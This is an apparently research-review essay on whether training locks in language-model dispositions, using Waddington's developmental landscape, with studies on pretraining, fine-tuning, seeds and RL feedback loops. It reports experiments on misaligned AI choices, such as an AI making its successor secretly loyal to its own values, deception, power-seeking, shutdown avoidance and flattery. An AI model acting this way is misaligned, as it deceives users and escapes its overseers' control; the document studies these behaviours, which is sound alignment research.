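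Loss of plasticity most closely resembles the end of competence in the embryo, after which a tissue no longer responds to a signal. Unlike a valley in Waddington's landscape, it does not pull the network back towards any particular state. It would preserve whatever the network had learned by then, whether honesty or flattery. How far the finding applies to chatbots is also uncertain because, as Springer and colleagues point out, most research on it used small models with small datasets or reinforcement learning.

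### Characters learned in pretraining

In a more specific form of this view for language models, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper compares the language model to an actor or author whose material is the real people and fictional characters in the training text. A chatbot's dispositions would then belong mainly to the character it plays.

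This proposal gives early training an important role without committing the model to one character. Pretraining supplies the repertoire of characters and probably makes some easier to bring out than others, but post-training selects among them. A model that can still play many characters is unlike a nerve cell, which can no longer become a skin cell. The proposal would imply commitment if post-training could not produce a character missing from the repertoire. But post-training also refines the character it selects, so the line between selecting an existing character and making a new one is unclear.

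In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how the model later behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. For others, they added documents in which AI systems behave badly, and for one model they removed most of the text about AI.

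The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, that is, against what the developers or users want. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the official specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

All the models then received the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The percentages below show how often models chose the misaligned action in situations resembling those in the artificial documents. The last column shows how often they did so when given an added instruction that the model is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

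| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good AI added only at the very end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad AI added only at the very end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

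Tice and colleagues found that pretraining still influenced a model's behavior after post-training. A model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI throughout chose the misaligned action less than half as often as the ordinary model. The gap was just as wide on situations from textbooks, for which the team had written no documents.

The case for commitment is much weaker. Post-training reduced the gap between the "good AI throughout" and "bad AI throughout" models from about 42 percentage points to 14. The model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI was slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If those documents had carved a valley, the model should have stayed worse than the ordinary one.

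The influence did not have to come early, either. The models in the "very end" rows got their documents in the final 1 billion tokens, half of which were artificial, and the good documents worked nearly as well there as when they were spread throughout pretraining. Pretraining seems to have mattered here because it came before post-training, rather than because its first stages closed off options.

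The dispositions may also have persisted partly because post-training did little to oppose them. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was mostly about deception and the pursuit of power. The experiment is therefore closer to the neutral dish than to the graft. On a separate personality questionnaire, post-training removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so the smaller differences in the table may be partly chance.

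Tice and colleagues also ran something close to a pure neutral-dish test. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, unrelated to the test situations. If pretraining had dug a valley and post-training had only pushed the ball partway up its side, the models should have returned towards their earlier behaviour. Earlier work on the "elasticity" of alignment had led the researchers to look for such a return, but the models stayed roughly where post-training had left them.

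### Whether longer pretraining makes a model more rigid

Waddington's picture suggests that the valleys get deeper as the ball rolls on, so a model should become harder to change the longer its pretraining lasts. Springer and colleagues found something close to the opposite when they gave the same kind of fine-tuning to saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3 per cent lower at following instructions and about 2 per cent lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

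Public checkpoints come from different points in the schedule that shrinks the step size, which could have distorted the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and let the step size fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed step size.

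In a simplified mathematical model, this happens because a network learns features one after another. Each new feature improves the network but also adds something that a disturbance can damage. Later features improve it less, so at some point the extra damage outweighs the improvement.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put the blame on sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. For a valley with the loss *hx*²/2, the sharpness is *h*, and one step of gradient descent changes the distance *x* from the bottom to

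*x*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − η*h*)*x*

The model settles at the bottom of a valley only if *h* is below 2/η. If *h* is larger, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started, so the model leaves the valley. Developers usually shrink the step size η towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper valleys than it could before. Rofin and colleagues argue that such a model then forgets more in fine-tuning. The final step size can't be the whole explanation, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small models. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at small step sizes.

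A steep valley in the training loss protects a model against small disturbances while that training continues, much as a steep valley on Waddington's hillside would hold a ball in place, but it can leave the model more exposed once the training changes. Fine-tuning replaces the loss that formed the valley, so the walls no longer push the model back, and each movement across the old valley removes more of what the model had learned than it would in a shallower one.

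Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each with different step sizes, and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Those trained with larger steps had lost more of their general skills, and their internal representations had moved further from the original. The result therefore depended on the route through fine-tuning, but this path dependence arose late in training rather than early.

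These results don't show that longer pretraining makes dispositions easier to change, because the experiments measured skills. A model can also lose old skills easily without being good at learning new behaviour. The longer-trained OLMo-1B did worse on the instruction-following that fine-tuning was meant to teach it. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one, so it may not have trained long enough to show the effect.

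## The view that the route through training matters little

The opposite view is that a model's data, its design and a general bias towards simple solutions determine how it turns out. Training runs with different seeds or a different order of examples would then be like balls released at different points above one wide valley, which all roll into it.

### Why training finds simple functions

In this argument, a function is the complete rule by which a network turns inputs into outputs. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. Suppose a network computes a function only if certain weights each lie in a particular tenth of their range, whatever the other weights are. A function that depends on 10 weights then takes up one part in 10¹⁰ of the weight space, and one that depends on 20 takes up one part in 10²⁰. Someone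 choosing weights at random would find the simpler function ten billion times as often.

The volume argument is that gradient descent is biased the same way, because a bigger region is easier to run into. The differences in size can be enormous. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a valley twice as wide in each of *N* directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, which is about 10³⁰ for only 100 weights.

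Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the bias toward simple functions in networks that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so such a network could in principle compute any of 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. Random weights produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The trained networks beat chance when the target function was simple, and their advantage shrank when the researchers weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range.

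To find out whether gradient descent really behaves like a random draw, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these counts with an estimate of how often random weights would give the same function, considering only weights that fit the training data *S*. That probability is

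*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*)

where *P*(*f*) is the share of all weight settings that produce the function *f*, and *P*(*S*) is the share that fit the data. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several network designs, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and judging film reviews.

The agreement between gradient descent and typical random solutions is weaker when data are scarce. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, which made it possible to estimate how well a typical random solution does. With 30 training pictures of digits, the basic network got 28.5 per cent of new pictures right when its weights were a typical random solution and 58.7 per cent when they came from gradient descent. With 600 pictures, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap usually narrowed as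 the data grew, but in one deeper network it widened from 8.3 points at 300 pictures to 12.6 at 600. Gradient descent therefore favours some solutions over others, and this matters most where the data leave many solutions open.

Not all supporters of the argument claim that training is a perfectly random draw. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call that version "likely false". They prefer one in which volume determines which low-loss region a run ends up in, but not where in that region it settles. They also estimate that random weights would match one trained language model with 31 million weights about once in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ tries, so the argument can only be about relative chances.

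### From functions to dispositions

In the 2020 experiments, two networks counted as having the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test examples. That definition is reasonable for recognising digits but too loose for a disposition such as flattery, which includes what a model does in situations unlike any in its training.

The experiments also started from random weights and normally stopped as soon as a network made no errors on its training examples. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and a short run may settle on a nearby solution even if a much larger region lies elsewhere. The experiments didn't test how hard it is to train a network out of what it has learned. A region's volume affects how likely a run is to enter it, but the difficulty of leaving depends on the height of the surrounding ridges, so a wide valley can be shallow and easy to leave.

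A bias towards simplicity need not favour good behaviour, either. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider a simple solution that is misaligned and a more complex one that does what the developers want. Suppose the simple one has a loss higher by Δ*ℓ* and a complexity lower by Δ*λ*, where *λ* is a measure that is smaller for broader valleys. If training behaves like a random draw weighted by how well each solution fits, then after *n* examples the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly

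Δ*λ* log *n* − *n*Δ*ℓ*

With Δ*λ* = 5 and Δ*ℓ* = 0.01, the simple solution is more likely until there are about 4,200 examples. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, Δ*ℓ* is zero, and more data of the same kind only increases the odds in favour of the simple one. For example, if pleasing the user were a simpler rule than honesty and fitted the training data just as well, every run might produce a model that learned to please, which would be a bad result even though the route mattered little.

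### Circuits that form on schedule

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads that together copy earlier patterns. One head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The other, the induction head, uses these records to find the last place where the current word occurred and makes the model more likely to predict whatever came next there. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the circuit helps a model complete "Dursleys" the second time it appears. It also makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

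"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in both small and large models, except those with a single layer, which cannot form them. The timing is less certain for the large models because the study had only 15 checkpoints of each.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, have since shown that the moment depends on the training set-up. It comes after roughly

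*N* = 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

tokens, where *B* is the number of text passages in each training step and *C* is the length of a passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, going from 16 to 512 passages per step moves the moment from about 46 million tokens to about 410 million. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference, and neither did the choice among three seeds. But induction heads never formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, or when the researchers removed too many of the repeated word pairs. Data and set-up decided both whether the circuit appeared and when, which is just what this view predicts.

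### One layout in four seeds

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compare training with the growth of an embryo, though without citing Waddington. They wanted to see how the parts of a network come to specialise, and for this they used susceptibilities, a measure that comes from physics. Take one attention head and one word in a text. Change the head's weights slightly in many random ways, and each time record the change in the model's overall loss, Δ*L*, and the loss on that one word minus the overall loss, *ℓ* − *L*. The susceptibility is

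*χ* = −Cov(Δ*L*, *ℓ* − *L*)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. If *χ* is negative, the changes that harm the model in general do particular harm to its prediction of this word, so the head normally helps to predict the word. If *χ* is positive, the head normally makes the word less likely.

The model had two layers, 16 heads and 3 million weights, so each token had 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. A program drew a map of 260,000 tokens, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together. Early in training, the map was a thin, jumbled streak. By the end, it looked like a striped snake, with word endings along its back, repeated patterns along its belly, and a fin of spaces that followed other spaces.

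Three more seeds produced much the same snake, but different heads became the induction heads. Counting from zero, they were heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in one run, and heads 1 and 3 in another. The fin also formed differently, with some of its tokens breaking away from the body during training in two of the four runs. Different routes to the same layout are what we would expect from canalisation, but reading the results this way is an inference.

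The matching shape is weaker evidence than the matching stripes and fins, because about 95 per cent of the variation lies along the length of the snake, which reflects only how strongly the heads as a whole help or hinder a word. The model was also tiny, although *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found rich structure of this kind in a model with 14 million weights and reports that it persists across model sizes.

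### Fifty pretraining runs

The broadest comparison of seeds is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It assembles ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 to 410 million weights. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the order of the text. Runs of the same size reached similar scores and went through the same phases at similar times. The researchers used statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into five states. The runs with 160 million weights moved from the second state to the third at step 18,000 of 143,000, give or take 800.

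Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both of them training models with 410 million weights. Their loss spiked, their scores fell suddenly, and their weights went back to an earlier state. The weights began to depart from the usual course long before the scores fell, yet the researchers needed at least 120,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. These runs look more like failures of training than like models that took another branch and developed a different character.

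Models with similar scores can give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models trained from different random seeds agreed on multiple-choice questions, using *κ*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a *κ* of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 63 per cent of the time. Part of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small can't answer many of the questions.

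Gender bias was the closest thing to a disposition that the study measured. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models suddenly acquired a strong preference for male words. Scores on the bias tests varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities from five of the seeds at each model size. The runs became more alike until about step 256, when they were all predicting little more than how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they learned to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. The loss fell throughout, including while the runs were growing apart.

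By the end of training, different seeds agreed closely on common words but were further apart on rare words than at the start. If dispositions follow the same pattern, runs should respond similarly to everyday requests and differ more in situations that the training text seldom covers, such as an AI system having a chance to avoid being shut down.

### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

The main reply to this view is that models with similar losses and circuits may still behave differently outside their training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues trace such differences to how networks compute their answers. Two of them, George Wang and Daniel Murfet, also worked on the snake maps, so the reply comes partly from people who have found striking similarities between models trained from different seeds. Those similarities concern how heads handle ordinary text, and an honest model and a deceptive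 one would both need induction heads for that.

A supporter of the view can answer that the bias towards simplicity applies to the whole function, including what it does in unfamiliar situations. This answer works if one solution is much simpler than the alternatives. If two solutions are about equally simple and fit the data equally well, the volume argument itself implies that some training runs will find one and some the other.

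### Agreement between runs is not lock-in

Even if every run acquired the same disposition, that would be canalisation, which can occur without lock-in. In a landscape with one valley, the signal alone determines where the state settles. If the signal stands for the training data, runs with different seeds all end in the same place, and new data move them all to a new one. For example, a model trained mostly on American text would probably use American spelling whatever its seed, and a little fine-tuning on British text would probably change that.

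In its extreme form, the view rules out lock-in. A pretrained model is one possible starting point, so if the starting point makes no difference, later training should take it wherever the same training would take a randomly initialized model. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of different pretraining remained after identical post-training, which counts against this extreme version. Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a disposition is easy to change, because there may be another valley that no random start would reach.

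| | Easy to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Every run acquires it** | There is one valley, and new data move it | There are several valleys, but every random start leads to the same one |
| **It varies between runs** | The ground is flat or the ridges are low | Runs end in different deep valleys |

If a disposition varies between training runs, developers can train several models and keep the one they prefer, however hard it would be to change the others. If every run produces the disposition, repeating the training won't help, and developers have to change the data, the objective or the design of the network.

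## The view that training keeps remaking the landscape

On the third view, a valley lasts only as long as the training that formed it. The loss depends on the examples, the rule that scores the answers and the design of the network, as well as the model's weights. If developers change the examples or the rule, every point on the surface can rise or fall, including the bottom of the model's valley and the ridges around it.

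Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe alignment methods, the techniques for making a model do what people want, in similar terms. Fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning from human preferences and DPO all change the data a model effectively learns from, which alters the loss landscape. The change is meant to guide training towards weights that produce the wanted behaviour. The model's starting weights can also affect the landscape. DPO, for example, compares the model with a frozen copy made before DPO began, so two models that start with different weights have different loss landscapes even if their data are identical.

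The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* predicts that, if the landscape stayed fixed, further training would undo a small nudge to the weights but not one strong enough to carry the model over a ridge. If training keeps remaking the landscape, this prediction holds only while the ridge lasts. One reply argues that some training processes are probably much more path-dependent than others, and that developers could take this into account when choosing between them.

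### Memories that differentiate like cells

Few researchers have worked out the comparison with Waddington mathematically. *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (Boukacem, Leary and colleagues, 2023) does so for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A classical Hopfield network stores patterns as low points on an energy surface, so that a damaged pattern moves downhill to the stored original. The generalised network in this study had 100 "memories", each a 28 × 28 pixel image that training gradually changed, so the researchers could see what the network had learned by looking at the images.

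To decide how strongly a new picture *σ* resembles, say, a 4, the network computes

score = *g*( Σᵢ *l*ᵢ (*M*ᵢ · *σ* / *T*)ⁿ )

*M*ᵢ · *σ* measures how well memory *i* matches the picture, and negative matches count as zero. The label *l*ᵢ, between −1 and 1, determines whether that memory counts for or against a 4. The temperature *T* rescales the matches, and *g* is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the memories and labels by gradient descent.

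The exponent *n* is the strength of the nonlinearity. If one memory matches a picture with a value of 1 and another with 0.9, the second contributes 73 per cent as much as the first at *n* = 3, but only 4 per cent as much at *n* = 30. At a high *n*, the few best matches therefore determine the decision.

At *n* = 30, the memories developed much like cells in an embryo. At first they all came to look like a 1. By about epoch 900 they had drifted together into a blend, typically of 1 and 9. Some then became 1s again, while the rest turned into a blend of 4, 7 and 9 and later split again. The memories that ended up as 3s and 5s were identical until epoch 1,800. The order was similar from run to run, with 1, 4 and 9 usually first and 0 and 2 last. At *n* = 3, the memories instead spread out towards most of the digits at about the same time, and each ended as a mixture of many digits.

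The blends are saddle points, which the memories approach together and leave in different directions. Boukacem and colleagues call the paths between these points canalised because many memories follow the same path even when details of the set-up differ.

The starting point could still affect the outcome even when the sequence was reproducible. In another experiment, the network learned only 1s, 7s and 9s, and its memories began close to either a 1 or a 7. At high temperature, the memories had more than one saddle to approach when *n* was low or high, and those that began near a 1 mostly ended as 1s. At intermediate values of *n*, only one saddle remained, and both starting points led to a balance of 1s and 7s. The extra saddles appeared and disappeared through fold bifurcations as *n* changed. The first view was therefore right about some of these networks and the second about others, depending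 on the value of *n* chosen in the design.

Raising the temperature also stopped some of the splits. The finished network then lost digits in roughly the reverse of the order it normally learned them, starting with 0 and 2, until only 1s were left. Boukacem and colleagues compare this to how biologists can keep cells in an intermediate, uncommitted state by supplying the right signals.

They also argue that the landscape for a single memory changes as the other memories move, and they liken the labels to the ropes under Waddington's surface. This is true, but only the part of the surface that one memory could reach, with the others held in place, changed. The loss as a function of all the weights together stayed the same throughout each run, because the training pictures and *n* were fixed.

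The earlier example of two features with the loss (1 − *a* − *b*)²/2 works the same way. For *a* alone, the bottom of the valley is at 1 − *b*, so it moves from 1 to 0.1 as *b* grows from 0 to 0.9, even though the surface over *a* and *b* together stays the same. If a disposition depends on only some of a model's weights, its landscape can shift during a training stage while the landscape over all the weights stays fixed.

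The study's experiments differ greatly from training a chatbot. Most used just 200 pictures, and a stored picture of a 4 is not a disposition. Boukacem and colleagues point to mathematical links between generalised Hopfield networks and transformers, but they leave open whether anything in a transformer would split in this way.

### A landscape that its occupants reshape

In *Sandscapes*, three of the same researchers later described a simpler model in which each unit changes the landscape for the others (Boukacem, Mani and Francois, 2026). Several units move among a set of target states. The units can stand for cells and the targets for cell types, or the units can stand for the memories of a Hopfield network. Each unit moves towards nearby targets, but less strongly towards those that already have many units. The name comes from sand dunes, which guide the grains that form them.

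The units move so as to lower the energy

*E* = −Σⱼ ln *z*ⱼ, where *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ exp(−*β*|*x*ᵢ − *ξ*ⱼ|²)

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of unit *i* and *ξ*ⱼ the position of target *j*. The exponential equals 1 if the unit is exactly on the target and falls towards 0 with distance, more steeply if *β* is large. Summing it over all units gives *z*ⱼ, roughly the number of units at target *j*. The logarithm makes each additional unit count for less. A second unit joining the first at a target lowers that target's term by 0.7, while a unit arriving at a nearly empty target with a *z*ⱼ of 0.01 lowers the term by 4.6. The energy is the sum of these terms over all targets, so it is low only if no target is left empty.

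The same rule makes the units split up, so nobody has to draw the branching valleys in advance. With two targets a distance *d* apart, the units stay together in the middle when *β* is below 2/*d*² and separate when it is higher. With three targets in a tall triangle, and *β* not too far above this threshold, the units first divide between the top and the base, and those at the base divide again later.

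*Sandscapes* contrasts such landscapes with "seascapes", which change on a schedule set from outside. One experiment shows the difference. After 500 units had spread across three targets, Boukacem and colleagues removed all the units at two of them. The valley that held the remaining units weakened and disappeared. These units drifted back towards the middle and split up again until all three targets were occupied. They lost their original fate although nothing had acted on them directly, because that fate had depended on other units occupying the other two targets.

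When the researchers also added new units steadily near one target, the landscape settled close to a binary flip. The new units' valley was about to vanish, so small differences could send them to either of the other two targets. This may explain why biologists keep finding flips in embryos, where dividing parent cells steadily supply new cells. When the researchers gave the model only the mature types of mouse blood cell and a stem-cell starting point, it produced a family tree close to the textbook one.

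*Sandscapes* models cells and memory units, not language models. The energy in its model is a fixed function of all the units' positions together, so the landscape changes only for each unit separately, unless someone adds or removes units. Its contrast with seascapes is still useful for thinking about training, though applying it there is an inference. A developer who switches to a new dataset changes the surface from outside, as in a seascape, while a model that learns from its own answers is closer to a sandscape.

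### What happens when the data change

A switch of training data can change the loss landscape, as a model with a single weight shows. In the first stage, the loss is (*w* − 1)², and training brings the weight to 1. In the second stage, the loss is (*w* + 1)², whose only valley is at −1. The weight is now on a slope, so training moves it toward −1. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after 20 steps the weight is at −0.98. The only remaining effect of the first stage is a delay of about three steps compared with a model that started the second stage at 0.

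If 90 per cent of the data in the second stage are still the old data, the loss becomes

0.9(*w* − 1)² + 0.1(*w* + 1)² = (*w* − 0.8)² + 0.36

This landscape has a single valley at 0.8, rather than a deep valley at 1 and a shallow one at −1. As developers replace more of the old data, the bottom of the valley moves smoothly from 1 to −1 without crossing a threshold. If they restore the old data, the weight moves back.

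The example favours the third view because two bowls of this shape always add up to a single bowl. A real network's loss can have ridges that come from the network's design or from data that both stages share. If the new data only tilt such a surface, as the signal *s* tilted the double well, the old valley remains until the tilt passes a threshold. Which view is right about two stages depends on how much of the old surface the new loss preserves.

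New data also tend to cover only part of what the model has learned. Suppose a model has two weights, and the first stage of training has the loss (*w*₁ − 1)² + (*w*₂ − 1)², which brings the model to (1, 1). The second stage has the loss (*w*₁ + 1)², which does not depend on *w*₂, so training moves only the first weight and the model ends at (−1, 1). A fresh model that starts at (0, 0) and goes through only the second stage ends at (−1, 0).

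The two models have the same loss, but their different training histories show in *w*₂. No ridge separates them, because the new surface is one long trough with a level floor. In the terms of the earlier tests, the model has a memory but is on flat ground, so its state is path-dependent without being any harder to reverse. If a third stage had data that required a *w*₂ of 0, the weight would get there in as many steps as it took to go from 0 to 1.

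Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the general problem underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. Underspecification could explain why Tice and colleagues' finished models kept their behaviour through unrelated training, but a new valley in the same place would also explain this.

In practice the floor is rarely level, since most weights in a real network serve several purposes. Suppose the loss in the second stage is (*w*₁ + 0.1*w*₂ + 1)², so the second weight slightly affects the new task. Training from (1, 1) then ends at about (−1.08, 0.79), and the second weight loses about a fifth of its value even though no example was meant to change it. A penalty on large weights can also shrink it. If developers add 0.01(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the original second-stage loss, *w*₂ halves about every 350 steps at the same step size, so a short stage would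 hardly affect it but a long one would erase it.

### Models that influence their own training data

The training data discussed so far came from outside the model. Reinforcement learning generates its data during training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so each change to the weights also changes what the model learns from next.

This can separate training runs even where the reward does not favour one outcome over another. Suppose that a question has several correct answers, all with the same reward. The average reward is then equally high however the model divides its attempts among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show why training with GRPO nevertheless tends to concentrate on one of them. The model samples its more probable answers more often, so those answers earn more of the reward and become more probable still. If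 two correct answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the logarithm of their ratio grows on average by

*η* × *a* × *K* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

at each step, where *η* is the step size, *K* is the number of answers sampled per question, and *a* measures how far a correct answer's reward is above the group's average. The further ahead the favourite is, the faster its lead grows.

The team tested this on a toy model with 20 possible answers, three of them correct. When the three started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most probable one won in all five runs. When they started out equal, one still came to dominate in every run, the first in three runs and the other two in one each. Training had amplified chance differences in the early samples, and these determined which answer won.

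An answer whose probability falls far enough is hard to bring back. An answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent appears in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight samples. Lochab and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, which is true only of training on the model's own samples. With SFT, developers can supply the rare answer themselves. If they want only that answer, the average push towards it in the simplest form of reinforcement learning is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its current probability. The push from an SFT example is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 1,000 times as large when *p* is 0.1 per cent. A disposition could therefore change quickly under one training method even if it looked locked in under another.

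*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same self-reinforcing pattern for GRPO and two related methods, GSPO and DAPO. But developers can weaken this pattern. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to give more weight to rare correct answers. On five sets of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion weights then solved an average of 73.2 per cent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 68.4 per cent under ordinary GRPO. Its success rate on single attempts stayed at about 34 per cent.

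Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, a penalty that Lochab and colleagues left out. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised case with this penalty and no sampling noise. In that case, training multiplies each strategy's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with how well the strategy does. Two equally successful strategies would keep their original proportions, so the starting model would still affect the result without any valley to preserve its influence.

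The reward can depend on the model too. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies training that rewards an answer for matching the model's own most common answer, with no outside check. If the majority answer stays the same and training keeps making it more common, the model ends up giving only that answer, whether it is right or wrong. This feedback creates valleys that don't come from outside data, and the model's starting preference determines which one it enters.

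Supervised training can involve similar loops. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods in which a model writes several answers, a filter selects some, and the selected answers become the next SFT data. In one such method, Constitutional AI, the filter is a set of written principles. If the same model writes and judges the answers, the process may amplify the model's biases.

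### When feedback creates a ridge

A simple case shows how such a loop could produce real commitment. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers flatter the user. The model answers each question twice, and its developers keep the pair only if both answers flatter or neither does. After training on what they kept, the share is

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

Flattery that starts at 60 per cent rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three rounds, while flattery that starts at 40 per cent falls to 31, 16 and then 4 per cent. The landscape has valleys at 0 and 100 per cent and a ridge at 50 per cent.

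Suppose the developers add some blunt answers written by people. If these make up 10 per cent of each round's data, a model that always flattered settles at about 89 per cent flattery and stays there. The flattering valley disappears, through a fold, only when they make up more than about 17 per cent. At 20 per cent, flattery takes ten rounds to fall below half, and it comes back if the developers stop adding blunt answers after nine.

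Other loops have no threshold. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses repeated training on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. Each new model learns to match the mixture exactly. If *P*ₜ stands for the model's probabilities after *t* rounds, *P*\* for those of the real text and *λ* for the share of text that the model wrote, then

*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*\* = *λ*(*P*ₜ − *P*\*)

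When the model has written 90 per cent of the text, its difference from the real text shrinks to 1 per cent of its original size after 44 rounds. Any fixed share of real text will eventually shrink the difference this much. When the model has written all of the text, nothing changes from round to round, so the landscape is again flat.

The pace depends heavily on what developers do with old data. In Hardt's analysis, if they keep everything from earlier rounds and each new batch is 10 per cent real, the remaining difference shrinks only as *t* to the power of −0.1, where *t* is the number of rounds. Halving the difference then takes about a thousand times as many rounds. A starting disposition could therefore survive for a very long time, because each new batch is such a small part of the accumulated data.

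The loops differ in how steep the feedback is, which was also the deciding factor in frog eggs. In Hardt's loop, training copies the model's tendencies in proportion, so even a little real text eventually determines the outcome. Keeping only matching pairs exaggerates whichever tendency is already stronger, so the outside data must be strong enough to overcome that. Hardt's result also requires the data to keep covering every relevant context. If a disposition shows only in situations missing from the data, even a large share of real text elsewhere may not change it.

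### Within a stage and between stages

How far the landscape stays fixed depends on the kind of training:

| Training | What changes along the way | What happens to the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or SFT on a fixed set of texts | The batches and usually the step size | It is fixed for all the weights together, but shifts for any one part of the network |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed questions and outside rewards | The answers the model tries | The average reward for each setting of the weights is fixed, but training gets information only from answers the model tries |
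| Training on answers the model itself selects or judges | The answers and how they are scored | It moves with the model |
| A move to a new stage | The data, the objective and often the method | A new surface replaces it, and old ridges survive only if the new loss preserves them |

Waddington's picture fits best within a training stage that uses fixed data. If someone disturbed a model in the middle of pretraining, the same slopes would still be there to bring it back. A valley that depended entirely on the old data disappears when the next stage starts, and whether the disposition survives then depends on whether the new data are relevant to it.

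The first and third views both predict that a disposition will survive unrelated training. If developers train directly against it, the first view predicts that it will resist until the training passes a threshold, while the third predicts that it will weaken steadily from the start and take about as much training to remove as it took to instill.

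## What could have an attractor: weights, character or conversation

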